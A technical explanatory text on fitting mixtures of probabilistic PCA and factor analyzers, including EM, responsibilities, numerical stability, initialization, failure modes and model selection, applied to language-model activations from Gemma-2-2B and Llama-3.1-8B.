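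The proof is difficult mainly because the algorithm chooses the clusters from the data. A false cluster could consist of only those points from two true subspaces that happen to lie near a single subspace. Liu and colleagues ruled this out by showing that any sufficiently large subset of a Gaussian sample still varies in every direction, however it is chosen. With 10,000 points per dimension, for example, the probability is at least 0.999 that this holds for every subset containing at least 30 per cent of the points.

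For 1,000 regions with ten axes each in 4,000 dimensions, K√(d/R) is 20,000. Leaving aside the unknown constant, the standard deviation of the noise would need to be about 20,000 times smaller than that of the signal along each axis. Halving the bound on the error would then require an eightfold increase in the signal-to-noise ratio. The theorem also applies only to the division with the lowest total error, which k-subspaces may never find.

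In practice the algorithm can do much better than the bound. Liu and colleagues simulated two clusters of 500 points in 100 dimensions, each near a subspace of dimension 20. Their results imply that about 0.1 per cent of points ended up in the wrong cluster at noise level δ = 0.3, 2 per cent at δ = 0.5, and 46 per cent at δ = 1, barely better than guessing. These noise levels are all too high for the bound to be informative unless its constants are small. The conditions of both theorems cannot be met at the scale of activations, so we have to judge k-subspaces by its results there.

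### Responsibilities

The likelihood rule starts from the mixture density p(x), the weighted sum of the K regional Gaussians. According to this model, an activation arises in two steps: a random choice of region, with probability πₖ for region k, and then a random draw from that region's Gaussian. Bayes' rule reverses the process and gives the probability that region k produced a given activation x. This is the region's responsibility for x,

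rₖ(x) = πₖ N(x | μₖ, Cₖ) / Σⱼ πⱼ N(x | μⱼ, Cⱼ).

The responsibilities for an activation sum to 1. One can assign the activation to the region with the largest responsibility or keep all the responsibilities as a soft assignment. Shafran and colleagues reconstruct an activation by summing the regions' approximations μₖ + Wₖẑₖ, each weighted by that region's responsibility, where ẑₖ is the posterior mean of the local coordinates in region k.

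An activation's responsibilities add up to 1 even when it is far from every region, so a responsibility near 1 means only that the other regions fit worse. The density p(x) shows whether any region fits well, and Tipping and Bishop suggest using it to measure how novel a data point is.

Taking logarithms separates the influences on the assignment:

ln rₖ(x) = ln πₖ − ½ ln|Cₖ| − ½ Dₖ² + a constant shared by all regions,

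where Dₖ² = (x − μₖ)ᵀCₖ⁻¹(x − μₖ) is the squared Mahalanobis distance, in which the region's own variance sets the scale in each direction. The first term favours common regions, and the second favours compact ones.

### Splitting the distance into two parts

Tipping and Bishop showed that for probabilistic PCA, the Mahalanobis distance is the sum of a term within the local subspace and a term for the reconstruction error. Consider one region and drop the index k. The columns of U are its R principal axes, and Λ is the diagonal matrix of the variances λ₁, …, λ_R along them, including noise. Let V hold d − R further unit vectors, perpendicular to U and to each other, so that U and V together form a complete set of axes. The covariance is then

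C = UΛUᵀ + σ²VVᵀ.

To invert a matrix in this form, one inverts the variance along each axis:

C⁻¹ = UΛ⁻¹Uᵀ + (1/σ²)VVᵀ.

Placing this between (x − μ)ᵀ and (x − μ) gives

D² = Σⱼ aⱼ²/λⱼ + E²/σ²,

where aⱼ = uⱼᵀ(x − μ) is the offset from the centroid along axis j. The length of Vᵀ(x − μ) is the distance from x to the local subspace, so its square is the reconstruction error E².

The nearest-subspace rule uses only E². The likelihood rule divides E² by the noise variance and adds a penalty for distance along the region's axes. This penalty is small along axes where the region varies widely. The same split applies to factor analysis if we first divide each coordinate by the square root of its noise variance ψᵢ. This rescaling makes all the noise variances equal to 1 and leaves D² unchanged, but E² is then measured in the rescaled coordinates.

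Take two equally common regions in a plane. Both have a horizontal axis with variance 1 along it and a noise variance of 0.1. Region A has its centroid at (0, 0) and region B at (10, 1). The activation to assign is (10, 0).

This activation lies exactly on A's axis, so A reconstructs it without error and the nearest-subspace rule assigns it to A. But it is ten standard deviations from A's centroid, so its D² for A is 10²/1 + 0/0.1 = 100. It lies directly below B's centroid, one unit from B's axis, so its D² for B is 0/1 + 1²/0.1 = 10. The regions have the same πₖ and |Cₖ|, so the likelihood rule depends only on D² here and assigns the activation to B with odds of e⁴⁵ to 1.

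The answer depends on the noise variance. The following table varies it in both regions while keeping the variance along the axes at 1.

| Noise variance | D² for A | D² for B | Responsibility of B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 100 | 10 | almost 1 |
| 0.011 | 100 | 91 | 0.99 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 100 | 0.5 |
| 0.009 | 100 | 111 | 0.004 |
| 0.001 | 100 | 1,000 | almost 0 |

As the noise variance goes to zero in all regions, the differences in E²/σ² between regions outgrow the differences in every other term. The region with the smallest reconstruction error receives a responsibility of 1, and the likelihood rule becomes the nearest-subspace rule. The other terms matter only if two regions reconstruct an activation equally well.

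Tipping and Bishop describe this limit as a soft assignment, with responsibilities proportional to πₖ exp(−E²/2). That expression omits the factor 1/σ² that appears in their formula for D², and including it makes the assignment hard.

### What changes in thousands of dimensions

In a space with thousands of dimensions, even small differences between regions produce responsibilities close to 0 or 1. Suppose two regions in 4,000 dimensions have the same centroid and the same ten axes, with the same variances along them, but one has 10 per cent more noise variance than the other. For a typical activation from the tighter region, E² is about 3,990 times that region's noise variance. The tighter region's log density is then higher by

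½ × 3,990 × (ln 1.1 − 1 + 1/1.1) = 8.8,

which means odds of about 6,500 to 1. By comparison, making the looser region a thousand times more common adds only 6.9 to its log odds. Soft assignments are therefore often soft in name only, and an error in the noise variance can move many activations to another region. Shafran and colleagues use one noise matrix for all regions, which removes differences of this kind but can introduce the errors described in the previous section.

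High dimension also reduces the danger in the example with A and B. If two centroids differ in a random direction, a ten-dimensional subspace of a 4,000-dimensional space contains on average 0.25 per cent of the squared distance between them. A distant region would then rarely reconstruct an activation well by accident, and the two rules would mostly agree. The danger returns if the centroids differ along directions in which activations vary within regions. This is plausible in a language model, because activations may also vary within a topic along the directions that distinguish broad topics, but it has to be checked for each network.

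### The reconstruction experiments

Tipping and Bishop compared the two rules on points from a hemisphere. They first drew 500 points with a little noise and fitted a mixture of 12 regions with two axes each. New points drawn from the fitted mixture lay about as close to the hemisphere as the original data.

They also fitted 12 VQPCA regions to the hemisphere data. For each method they kept the best of 100 runs, judged by lowest reconstruction error for VQPCA and highest likelihood for the mixture. To map the regions, they sampled noise-free points from the hemisphere and, for both methods, assigned each point to the region that reconstructed it best. The mixture's regions were compact patches, but some of VQPCA's regions were split into disconnected pieces.

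The disconnected pieces arise because the planes intersect. The points equally far from two intersecting planes form two further planes, which bisect the angles between the original two and divide space into four wedges. Opposite wedges are closer to the same original plane. If the original planes intersect beneath the surface of the hemisphere, opposite wedges can both reach the surface, and one region then has two separate parts. The mixture avoids such solutions because points far from a region's centroid would have a low density. In 4,000 dimensions, two ten-dimensional subspaces generally do not intersect, so disconnected regions are probably less common with activations than on the hemisphere.

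Tipping and Bishop also measured reconstruction error on six data sets, averaging over 100 runs with random starts.

| Data set | Points | Coordinates | Regions | Axes per region | Lower training error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hemisphere | 500 | 3 | 12 | 2 | VQPCA |
| Oil pipeline measurements | 500 | 12 | 12 | 2 | mixture |
| Handwritten digit 1 | 500 | 64 | 10 | 10 | VQPCA |
| Handwritten digit 2 | 500 | 64 | 10 | 10 | about equal |
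| Blocks of a photograph | 500 | 64 | 8 | 4 | VQPCA |
| EEG signal | 300 | 30 | 8 | 5 | VQPCA |

VQPCA had the lower training error on four of the six, as expected, since it minimizes this error directly. All the differences were modest, with the mixture's average error within 12 per cent of VQPCA's on both training and test data.

The oil data were the exception, with a lower error for the mixture than for VQPCA on both training and test data. These data form several separate clusters, each a smooth two-dimensional sheet. Many of VQPCA's regions extended over more than one cluster, which Tipping and Bishop attributed to poor local minima. The mixture avoided such solutions because they have a low likelihood. No model of the same size can have a lower training error than the best possible VQPCA solution, so the mixture's training error was lower only because VQPCA often failed to find a good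 solution from a random start.

On new data, the mixture's error usually increased by a smaller proportion than VQPCA's. The difference was largest for the photograph, where the test blocks came from a different part of the picture and the mixture did much better. Tipping and Bishop suggest this is probably because soft assignments let points from neighbouring regions influence each region's axes, which smooths the estimates. With activations, responsibilities are often so close to 0 or 1 that this benefit may be much smaller.

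In a separate test of image compression, they cut a 720 × 360 pixel photograph into 4,050 blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and trained on the left half. The mixture had 12 regions with four axes each. Every method compressed the image to half a bit per pixel, or 32 bits per block. For the mixture, this included the roughly 3.6 bits needed to label each block's region. The normalized error on the right half was 0.071 for global PCA, 0.062 for VQPCA and 0.057 for the mixture.

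Tipping and Bishop combined the two rules. They fitted the regions by maximizing the likelihood, then encoded each image block with the region that reconstructed it best. This shows that one can choose the rule for fitting separately from the rule for assignment, although the evidence comes from a single photograph.

### Compressing activations or segmenting them

For compression, the nearest-subspace rule is the right choice for the final assignment, because it assigns each activation to the region that reconstructs it with the smallest error. The activations in a region don't need to resemble each other, as long as their labels and local coordinates reproduce them accurately. The image result suggests that fitting by likelihood first can still help, especially on new data.

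The likelihood rule is better for segmenting activations into groups that a researcher can interpret. A centroid describes a region only if the region's activations lie near it, and the nearest-subspace rule does not ensure this. In the example, that rule would group (10, 0) with activations ten standard deviations away, even though another group is much closer.

The likelihood rule can also fail, because it assumes that each region is Gaussian. Under a Gaussian, an activation ten standard deviations from the centroid is practically impossible. If region A had a long tail along its axis, the activation at (10, 0) could still belong to A. The mixture would nevertheless assign it to B or, with more regions available, split A into several shorter regions along that axis. Two regions that lie end to end along nearly the same axis may therefore be parts of a single region.

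Applying both rules takes almost no more computation than applying one, because both need the offsets along each region's axes and the reconstruction error. With 32,000 regions, ten axes per region and 4,000 dimensions, the projections they share take about 1.3 billion multiplications per activation. Activations that the two rules assign to different regions are worth inspecting. If there are many of them, the regions depend heavily on the estimated noise and on the Gaussian assumption.

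## Fitting the mixture to activations

Fitting a mixture means finding the shares πₖ, centroids μₖ, loadings Wₖ and noise variances that give the N activations the highest log-likelihood,

L = Σₙ ln Σₖ πₖ N(xₙ | μₖ, Cₖ).

We could fit each region separately if we knew which region produced each activation, but to infer this we need the regions' parameters. Expectation-maximization (EM) therefore alternates between two steps. The E-step computes the responsibilities from the current parameters. The M-step then refits every region, weighting each activation by that region's responsibility for it.

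### EM for a mixture of probabilistic PCA models

The algorithm of Tipping and Bishop starts from initial values and repeats these steps until L stops rising:

1. Compute each region's responsibility for each activation, rₙₖ = rₖ(xₙ).
2. Set each region's share to its average responsibility, πₖ = (1/N) Σₙ rₙₖ.
3. Move each centroid to the weighted mean, μₖ = Σₙ rₙₖ xₙ / Σₙ rₙₖ.
4. Compute each region's weighted covariance matrix, Sₖ = Σₙ rₙₖ (xₙ − μₖ)(xₙ − μₖ)ᵀ / Σₙ rₙₖ.
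5. Find the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of Sₖ, and compute σₖ² and Wₖ from them with the explicit solution for a single region.

Every region thus carries out its own weighted PCA.

With d = 4,000, each Sₖ has 16 million entries, and its eigendecomposition takes on the order of d³ operations for every region in every pass. Tipping and Bishop therefore give an alternative to step 5 that improves the old loadings without solving for the best ones. With Mₖ = WₖᵀWₖ + σₖ²I, the new values are

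Wₖ′ = SₖWₖ(σₖ²I + Mₖ⁻¹WₖᵀSₖWₖ)⁻¹ and σₖ²′ = (1/d) tr(Sₖ − SₖWₖMₖ⁻¹Wₖ′ᵀ).

These formulas depend on Sₖ only through its trace and the product SₖWₖ, so we never have to build Sₖ. For each activation, we compute the R numbers (xₙ − μₖ)ᵀWₖ and then multiply them by xₙ − μₖ. The computation per region falls from the order of Nd² to NdR, which is 400 times less for ten axes in 4,000 dimensions.

In this example, a single region in two dimensions has variance 9 along the first coordinate, variance 1 along the second and no correlation. The model has one loading, which starts at 45 degrees to the correct axis. The log-likelihoods below are per activation and leave out a constant.

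| Stage | Loading | Noise variance | Log-likelihood |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | (1, 1) | 1 | −3.88 |
| After one update | (2.08, 0.23) | 1.85 | −2.23 |
| After two updates | (2.31, 0.03) | 1.53 | −2.16 |
| Best solution | (2.83, 0) | 1 | −2.10 |

Two updates bring the loading within one degree of the correct direction. Its length and the noise variance take longer to settle.

### EM for a mixture of factor analyzers

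Factor analysis has no explicit solution to use in step 5, so Ghahramani and Hinton treat the local coordinates as missing data too. Let Bₖ = Wₖᵀ(WₖWₖᵀ + Ψ)⁻¹. Their algorithm repeats these steps:

1. Compute the responsibilities rₙₖ as before, with Cₖ = WₖWₖᵀ + Ψ.
2. Compute the expected local coordinates of each activation in each region, ⟨z⟩ₙₖ = Bₖ(xₙ − μₖ), and their expected products, ⟨zzᵀ⟩ₙₖ = I − BₖWₖ + ⟨z⟩ₙₖ⟨z⟩ₙₖᵀ.
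3. Update the loadings and the centroid together. Append a 1 to the local coordinates, z̃ = (z, 1), and append the centroid to the loadings as an extra column, W̃ₖ = [Wₖ μₖ]. The new values are W̃ₖ = (Σₙ rₙₖ xₙ⟨z̃⟩ₙₖᵀ)(Σₙ rₙₖ⟨z̃z̃ᵀ⟩ₙₖ)⁻¹.
4. Update the shared noise matrix, Ψ = (1/N) diag{Σₙ Σₖ rₙₖ (xₙ − W̃ₖ⟨z̃⟩ₙₖ)xₙᵀ}, where diag sets all off-diagonal entries to zero.
5. Set πₖ to the average responsibility, as before.

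Step 3 is a linear regression of the activations on their local coordinates, with the centroid as the intercept and the loadings as the slopes. As in ordinary regression, we have to estimate the intercept and slopes together, because changing either changes the best value of the other. Suppose a region has one loading and an average local coordinate of 0.5. In one coordinate of the activations, the weighted average is 12 and the new loading is 4. The loading accounts for 4 × 0.5 = 2 units of that average, so the centroid moves to 10 instead of 12. When the algorithm has converged, the local coordinates average zero and the centroid equals the weighted mean.

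The standard form of EM for probabilistic PCA mixtures has the same coupling. Tipping and Bishop avoid it with a two-stage procedure. The first stage ignores the local coordinates and moves each centroid to the weighted mean of the data. The second stage updates the loadings and noise around the new centroid. They say this simplifies the formulas and speeds up convergence.

### Why the likelihood never falls

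The logarithm is a concave function, so the logarithm of a weighted average is at least as large as the weighted average of the logarithms. For any weights rₙₖ that sum to 1 over the regions,

ln Σₖ πₖ N(xₙ | μₖ, Cₖ) ≥ Σₖ rₙₖ ln[πₖ N(xₙ | μₖ, Cₖ) / rₙₖ].

The right-hand side, summed over all activations, is a lower bound on L. The E-step sets the weights to the current responsibilities, which makes every term in square brackets equal to p(xₙ) and so raises the bound to L. The M-step then changes the parameters to raise the bound further, and L must rise at least as much because it can't lie below the bound. The M-step only has to increase the bound, not maximize it, so a single update of the loadings is enough.

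EM can still stop at a poor solution. Suppose activations on a line form three clusters at 0, 10 and 100, each with variance 1 and the same number of activations, and we fit three regions. If two regions start at 100, the third has to cover both other clusters, so it settles at 5 with a variance of 26. A region at 100 has a responsibility below e⁻⁴⁰⁰⁰ for activations at 10, which a computer rounds to zero, so EM cannot move it there. The average log-likelihood per activation stays 0.62 below that of the correct solution. The starting point is important because a mixture with thousands of regions can go wrong like this in many ways.

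### Avoiding d × d matrices

Each density N(xₙ | μₖ, Cₖ) requires the inverse and determinant of a d × d matrix. Storing 32,000 such matrices for 4,000 dimensions would take about two terabytes at four bytes per number. But Cₖ is a diagonal matrix plus a matrix of rank R, and two identities reduce the work to the R × R matrix

Lₖ = I + WₖᵀΨ⁻¹Wₖ.

The Woodbury identity gives the inverse and the matrix determinant lemma gives the determinant:

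Cₖ⁻¹ = Ψ⁻¹ − Ψ⁻¹WₖLₖ⁻¹WₖᵀΨ⁻¹ and ln|Cₖ| = ln|Lₖ| + Σᵢ ln ψᵢ.

One can check the first identity by multiplying its right-hand side by Cₖ = Ψ + WₖWₖᵀ. The result is I + WₖWₖᵀΨ⁻¹ − Wₖ(I + WₖᵀΨ⁻¹Wₖ)Lₖ⁻¹WₖᵀΨ⁻¹. The factor in brackets is Lₖ, which cancels Lₖ⁻¹, so the last two terms sum to zero and leave I.

The squared Mahalanobis distance is then the sum of the squared offsets from the centroid, each divided by its noise variance, minus vᵀLₖ⁻¹v. Here v = WₖᵀΨ⁻¹(x − μₖ) is a vector of R numbers. For three coordinates with noise variance 1, a single loading (1, 1, 1) and an offset of (2, 0, 0), the sum is 4, Lₖ is 1 + 3 = 4 and v is 2, so the squared distance is 4 − 2²/4 = 3. For probabilistic PCA, Ψ = σₖ²I, and the matrix Mₖ from the EM updates gives Cₖ⁻¹ = (I − WₖMₖ⁻¹Wₖᵀ)/σₖ².

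*Large-scale gradient-based training of Mixtures of Factor Analyzers* (Gepperth, 2023) describes each region by its precision matrix, the inverse of the covariance. This matrix is Pₖ = Eₖ − ΓₖΓₖᵀ, with Eₖ diagonal and Γₖ of size d × R, so computing the distance requires no inversion. Because of the minus sign, Pₖ is no longer a valid precision matrix if a column of Γₖ grows too long, and the density is then undefined. Gepperth therefore checks the eigenvalues of an R × R matrix after every training step and shortens any column that has become too long. The precision form saves little computation here. With ten axes in 4,000 dimensions, inverting Lₖ takes on the order of a thousand operations, while computing v takes 40,000 for every activation. The covariance form is also valid whenever the noise variances are positive.

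### Densities too large or too small to store

In thousands of dimensions, the densities are too large or too small to store as standard double-precision numbers, which range only from about e⁻⁷⁴⁵ to e⁷⁰⁹. With 1,000 regions, the reconstructions of Shafran and colleagues had a mean squared error per coordinate of about 0.005 at layer 8 of Llama-3.1-8B and 5.4 at layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B. If we take these as noise variances and ignore the axes, a typical activation has a density of about e⁵⁰⁰⁰ in Llama, which has 4,096 coordinates, and about e⁻⁵²⁰⁰ in Gemma, which has 2,304. The densities would overflow to infinity in Llama and underflow to zero in Gemma, so responsibilities computed directly from them would be undefined.

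The usual remedy, log-sum-exp, works with the logarithms aₖ = ln πₖ + ln N(x | μₖ, Cₖ) and subtracts the largest of them, m, before exponentiating:

ln p(x) = m + ln Σₖ exp(aₖ − m) and rₖ = exp(aₖ − ln p(x)).

Suppose three regions have the values −5,000, −5,002 and −5,010. Subtracting the largest, −5,000, from each leaves 0, −2 and −10, whose exponentials are 1, 0.135 and 0.00005. These sum to 1.135, so ln p(x) is −4,999.87, and the responsibilities are 0.88, 0.12 and 0.00004. The largest term is always 1, so the sum can't overflow or round to zero. If the computer rounds a smaller term to zero, that region's responsibility is negligible.

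### Gradient descent on 100 million activations

EM has to compute the responsibilities for the entire data set before it can change any parameter. For 100 million activations and 32,000 regions, that means 3.2 trillion responsibilities per pass. At two bytes per number, the activations from one layer of Llama take up about 800 gigabytes. Gepperth considers EM infeasible at large scale for this reason, and notes that small-batch versions of EM add settings that are hard to tune. He recommends stochastic gradient descent, which changes the parameters a little after each small batch of activations.

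Shafran and colleagues also use gradient descent, minimizing the average of −ln p(x) over each batch. The gradient of L with respect to a centroid is

∂L/∂μₖ = Σₙ rₙₖ Cₖ⁻¹(xₙ − μₖ).

This is zero exactly when μₖ is the weighted mean from step 3 of the probabilistic PCA algorithm, so both methods have the same possible solutions. Gradient descent lacks the guarantee that the likelihood never falls, because a step can be too long or a batch unrepresentative. It also requires a learning rate, which Ghahramani and Hinton's exact algorithm had made unnecessary.

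The twelve large mixtures cover two networks, two layers in each and three sizes:

| Setting | Choice |
| --- | --- |
| Layers | 6 and 18 in Gemma-2-2B, 8 and 22 in Llama-3.1-8B |
| Regions | about 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 |
| Axes per region | 10 |
| Training data | 100 million activations from The Pile |
| Initial centroids | k-means on a random sample of 4 million activations |
| Initial shares | equal, πₖ = 1/K |
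| Initial loadings | random entries with mean 0 and variance 1 |
| Initial noise | variance 1 in every coordinate, shared by all regions |

Gemma-2-2B has 26 layers and Llama-3.1-8B has 32, so the earlier layer in each network is closer to a quarter of the depth than to the third that Shafran and colleagues state. With 32,000 regions, each region has on average 125 activations for k-means and 3,125 for the full training. The largest Llama mixture has about 1.4 billion parameters, nearly all in the loadings.

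The loadings can't start at zero, because the gradient with respect to Wₖ is zero there and gradient descent would never move them. But random entries of variance 1 give each loading a squared length of about d, whatever the scale of the activations. At layer 8 of Llama, the squared distance from an activation to the nearest of 1,000 k-means centroids averages about 29, but the initial model has a variance of about 4,096 along each of ten random directions, which is far too much unless one rescales the activations first. At layer 18 of Gemma, the average squared distance is about 17,600 and the initial model's total variance is about 25,000, a reasonable match. Starting from the leading principal axes of each k-means cluster would give loadings of the right length at every layer.

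Shafran and colleagues report a batch size of 256, a learning rate of 0.001 and 400 passes through the data for the much smaller mixtures in their benchmark tests, which have 25 to 250 regions. These values are a possible starting point, but they may not suit a mixture with 32,000 regions. They have also released their code and the twelve fitted mixtures, so anyone interested in the four layers above can skip the training.

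### Three ways to choose the first centroids

Shafran and colleagues compared k-means with two ways of choosing the initial centroids that need less compute. One uses randomly chosen activations, and the other draws centroids from a Gaussian around the origin without using the data. All other settings were the same.

| Initial centroids | Steps to convergence | Distance between final centroids (mean ± standard deviation) | Final likelihood |
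| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random activations | 26,136 | 143.76 ± 106.18 | lower than k-means |
| k-means | 28,008 | 108.26 ± 65.41 | better than random activations |
| Random Gaussian vectors | 38,880 | 71.92 ± 10.33 | relatively low, often a poor solution |

The paper describes the final likelihoods only in words, so it isn't clear how much better k-means initialization is than starting from random activations. Fitting took 7 per cent more steps with k-means initialization, not counting k-means itself, which according to the paper scales less well to very large data sets. Running k-means on 4 per cent of the activations reduces the computation. The random Gaussian start was the slowest of the three and also gave poor results.

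The step counts depend on a strict rule that stops training when the log-likelihood changes by less than 0.001 between successive iterations. In 4,096 dimensions, the log density of an activation has a standard deviation of about 45 even if the model is exactly right, so the average over a batch of 256 has a standard deviation of almost 3. Two different batches would agree to within 0.001 only by luck. All three step counts are multiples of 72, which suggests that Shafran and colleagues checked for convergence at regular intervals, perhaps on the same data each time. Such a rule should be applied to a fixed set of activations.

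Random Gaussian vectors in a high-dimensional space are all nearly the same distance apart, so the small spread of 10.33 in the distances between centroids suggests that many centroids had not moved far from their arbitrary starting positions. The spread is large when the centroids start at random activations, which Shafran and colleagues interpret as less even coverage of the data. It could also reflect a few extreme activations that became centroids at the start and kept their regions.

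Gepperth had more success with random centroids. His mixtures of 25 regions with four axes each converged in all ten runs on images of handwritten digits and of clothing. He considers it essential that the centroids settle before the loadings and noise, so he trained only the centroids for the first 15 passes and everything together for the next 50. Starting from k-means has a similar effect, because the centroids are already in sensible places when the loadings begin to change. Gepperth's method might also help with thousands of regions. However, his runs used only three of the ten classes in each data set, and reliable convergence doesn't show that the solutions were good.

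### How fitting fails

A poor fit can come from the model rather than the training algorithm. In a synthetic test in *Structuring Sparsity* (2026), each data point was a sum of points from several low-dimensional shapes. The published MFA failed to recover the shapes because a mixture assigns each point to one region instead of modeling it as a sum of contributions from several. Better training can't correct this mismatch, but it can prevent or repair the following four failures.

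**A region can collapse onto a few activations** if each region has its own noise variance. Tipping and Bishop point out that in the solution for probabilistic PCA, σₖ² is positive only if the region's covariance matrix has rank greater than R. The covariance of n activations has rank at most n − 1, so a region with ten axes needs at least 12 activations. With fewer, the local subspace passes through all of them and the noise variance falls to zero. In 4,000 dimensions, every tenfold drop in the noise variance adds about 4,600 to the log density of each of these activations, so the likelihood has no upper limit. The signs are a tiny share πₖ, a noise variance close to zero, and a likelihood that jumps on the training data but not on held-out data.

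The standard remedy for collapse is a lower limit on the noise variance. Gepperth imposes one by capping the precisions, which would otherwise grow without bound for pixels that never change. The limit has to suit the data, since the reconstruction errors at layer 8 of Llama and layer 18 of Gemma differ by a factor of about a thousand. Ghahramani and Hinton's shared noise matrix also protects against collapse, because a single region can't reduce the noise on its own. Shafran and colleagues have the same protection, though the shared variance of a coordinate that hardly varies in any region could still fall towards zero.

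**A region is empty.** If a region's responsibilities are practically zero for all activations, step 3 of the probabilistic PCA algorithm divides zero by zero. Gradient descent still runs, but the gradient for the region's centroid and loadings is also zero, so the region stays empty. To find empty regions, one counts the activations for which each region has the largest responsibility. Starting every centroid at a data point or a k-means centre, as Shafran and colleagues do, makes the problem less likely because each region begins near some activations. One can remove regions that become empty later. Ghahramani and Hinton mention pruning as an efficient way to choose the size of a mixture, though it reduces performance somewhat.

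**Two regions have the same centroid.** If two regions start with identical parameters, they have equal responsibilities and receive identical updates, so neither EM nor gradient descent separates them. Random loadings make their parameters differ, but two regions that start close together may still end up describing the same activations. The distance from each centroid to its nearest neighbour reveals this better than the average distance between centroids. Among 1,000 centroids there are 499,500 pairs, so even if every centroid had an exact duplicate, only 0.1 per cent of the distances would be zero, which would barely change the average. Two regions that repeatedly share responsibility for the same activations may also be duplicates, since responsibilities in high dimensions are usually close to 0 or 1.

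Shafran and colleagues suggest redrawing a random starting point when it lies too close to another. If two regions duplicate each other after training, one can remove either of them or move it to activations that the mixture fits badly. Comparing their local subspaces first is worthwhile, because two regions with the same centroid but different axes may describe two real kinds of variation.

The loadings within a region can duplicate each other in the same way. Gepperth notes that a solution with two identical columns is a stationary point where training can get stuck. He prevents this by making the columns linearly independent again after every step.

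**A few extreme activations can get their own region.** K-means minimizes squared distance, so extreme activations influence it heavily. At layer 22 of Llama, the average squared distance to the nearest of 1,000 k-means centroids is about 350. An activation 300 units from its centroid in a single coordinate adds 90,000 to the total, as much as about 250 ordinary activations. K-means can therefore reduce its total error by placing a centroid near a handful of such activations, and the mixture then starts with a region there. These regions have centroids of unusual length and contain few activations, often all from the same position in a text.

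Excluding the beginning-of-text token before running k-means removes many of the extreme activations. A very low density p(x) can help identify the rest, and Gepperth demonstrates this kind of outlier detection on images. A mixture with few regions works best for this, because one with many regions may have fitted a region to the extreme activations, which would give them a high density.

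## Choosing the number of regions and axes, and checking that the regions are real

A mixture can train without problems and still have more regions than the data support, or too few axes per region. It can also fit well when the activations form no separate regions.

### How much data each region has

An activation in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 coordinates. With ten axes, the covariance of one region has the following number of free parameters.

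| Covariance of one region | Formula | Free parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full | d(d + 1)/2 | 8,390,656 |
| Factor analysis with its own noise variances | dR + d − R(R − 1)/2 | 45,011 |
| Probabilistic PCA | dR + 1 − R(R − 1)/2 | 40,916 |

The subtracted term, 45 for ten axes, is the number of angles in the rotation Q, which does not affect the density. The centroid adds 4,096 parameters in every case.

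Shafran and colleagues fit 32,000 regions to 100 million training activations, an average of 3,125 per region, which is fewer than the number of dimensions. A full covariance matrix estimated from 3,125 activations has zero variance in at least 972 directions, so it has no inverse and the region collapses. A model with ten axes avoids this and estimates about 45,000 parameters per region from 12.8 million measured numbers.

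That ratio makes the axes look more reliable than they are, because sampling noise can tilt an axis towards any of the other 4,095 dimensions. Suppose a region has noise variance 1 in every direction and extra variance s along one true axis. With n activations and γ = d/n, a standard result from random matrix theory gives the squared cosine of the angle between the estimated axis and the true one as approximately

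(1 − γ/s²) / (1 + γ/s) if s > √γ, and 0 otherwise.

A squared cosine of 1 means that the estimate is exact, and 0 means that it is unrelated to the true axis.

| Extra variance s | 1,000 regions (n = 100,000) | 8,000 regions (n = 12,500) | 32,000 regions (n = 3,125) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.51 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

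Sampling noise can also produce spurious axes. In a region with no structure, the largest sample variance along any direction is about (1 + √γ)² times the true noise variance, where γ is the number of dimensions divided by the number of activations. This factor is 1.4 with 100,000 activations and 4.6 with 3,125, so in a small region an axis with four times the noise variance may be due to sampling noise alone.

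The strongest axes in the published mixtures are probably well above this level. Reconstruction errors at layer 22 of Llama suggest that the ten axes of a region in the largest mixture have, on average, about 190 times the noise variance. The weakest axes are less certain, because sampling error can mix the tenth with an eleventh that the model leaves out. If the tenth has only 5 per cent more variance than the eleventh, roughly 13 per cent of the estimated tenth axis's squared length will lie along the eleventh when the region has 3,125 activations. With 100,000 activations, the figure is 0.4 per cent.

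Even 3,125 overstates the evidence for many regions, because some have far fewer activations than the average and activations from the same passage are not independent.

### The spiral test

Tipping and Bishop measured how much excess parameters hurt a mixture's fit to new data. They fitted four mixtures, each with eight regions, to 100 noisy points along a three-dimensional spiral, which left about 12 points per region. They then scored each mixture on 1,000 new points by log-likelihood per point, where higher is better.

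| Covariance of each region | Free parameters | Training | Test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One variance for all directions | 1 | −3.14 | −3.68 |
| Diagonal | 3 | −2.74 | −3.43 |
| Probabilistic PCA, rank 1 | 4 | −1.65 | −2.37 |
| Full | 6 | −1.47 | −3.09 |

The full-covariance mixture had the best training score, but its score dropped by 1.62 on new points. The rank-1 mixture dropped by only 0.72 and scored higher on those points. The number of parameters doesn't fully explain these differences, since the diagonal model has only one fewer than the rank-1 model but did much worse on both sets. The diagonal model's ellipsoids have to line up with the coordinate axes even where the spiral doesn't, whereas a rank-1 region can point along the curve.

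In three dimensions, there is only one rank between a single variance and a full covariance, so the test cannot show whether ten axes are better than five or fifty for activations. It does show that the training likelihood is not enough to choose the number of axes.

### Methods for choosing K and R

**Held-out likelihood** is the most direct method. One fits mixtures of several sizes and keeps the one with the highest average ln p(x) on activations from documents not used in training. The log density varies a lot between activations, but the comparison is still precise because every mixture can be scored on the same set. The difficulty is that trying even three values of K and five of R takes fifteen large training runs for each layer.

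In *Bayesian PCA*, Bishop modeled images of the handwritten digits 2, 3 and 4, trying nine values for the number of regions K and ten for the rank R, which was the same in every region. The best of the 90 combinations had six regions with 50 axes each, in a space of 64 dimensions. Fifty was the highest rank he tried, so a higher one might have done better. Letting the rank differ between regions would have made an exhaustive search impractical, since ten candidate ranks for each of six regions give a million combinations.

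**The Bayesian information criterion (BIC)** needs no held-out data. It subtracts ½m ln N from the training log-likelihood of a model with m parameters and N data points. With a shared noise matrix, an extra region of rank 10 adds 45,012 parameters, including its centroid and share. For 100 million activations, the penalty is about 415,000, or 133 for each of the region's 3,125 activations. To offset the penalty, the new region has to reduce their squared reconstruction error by about 6 per cent of its usual value.

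But only 3,125 activations carry information about the region's loadings. Using that number for N reduces the penalty from 133 to 58 per activation, so the preferred number of regions depends on which N is used, and BIC has no rule for choosing it. BIC also relies on the likelihood having a single sharp peak in every parameter. This approximation fails when comparing K regions with K + 1, because an extra region with a share of zero can have any centroid and any axes without changing the likelihood.

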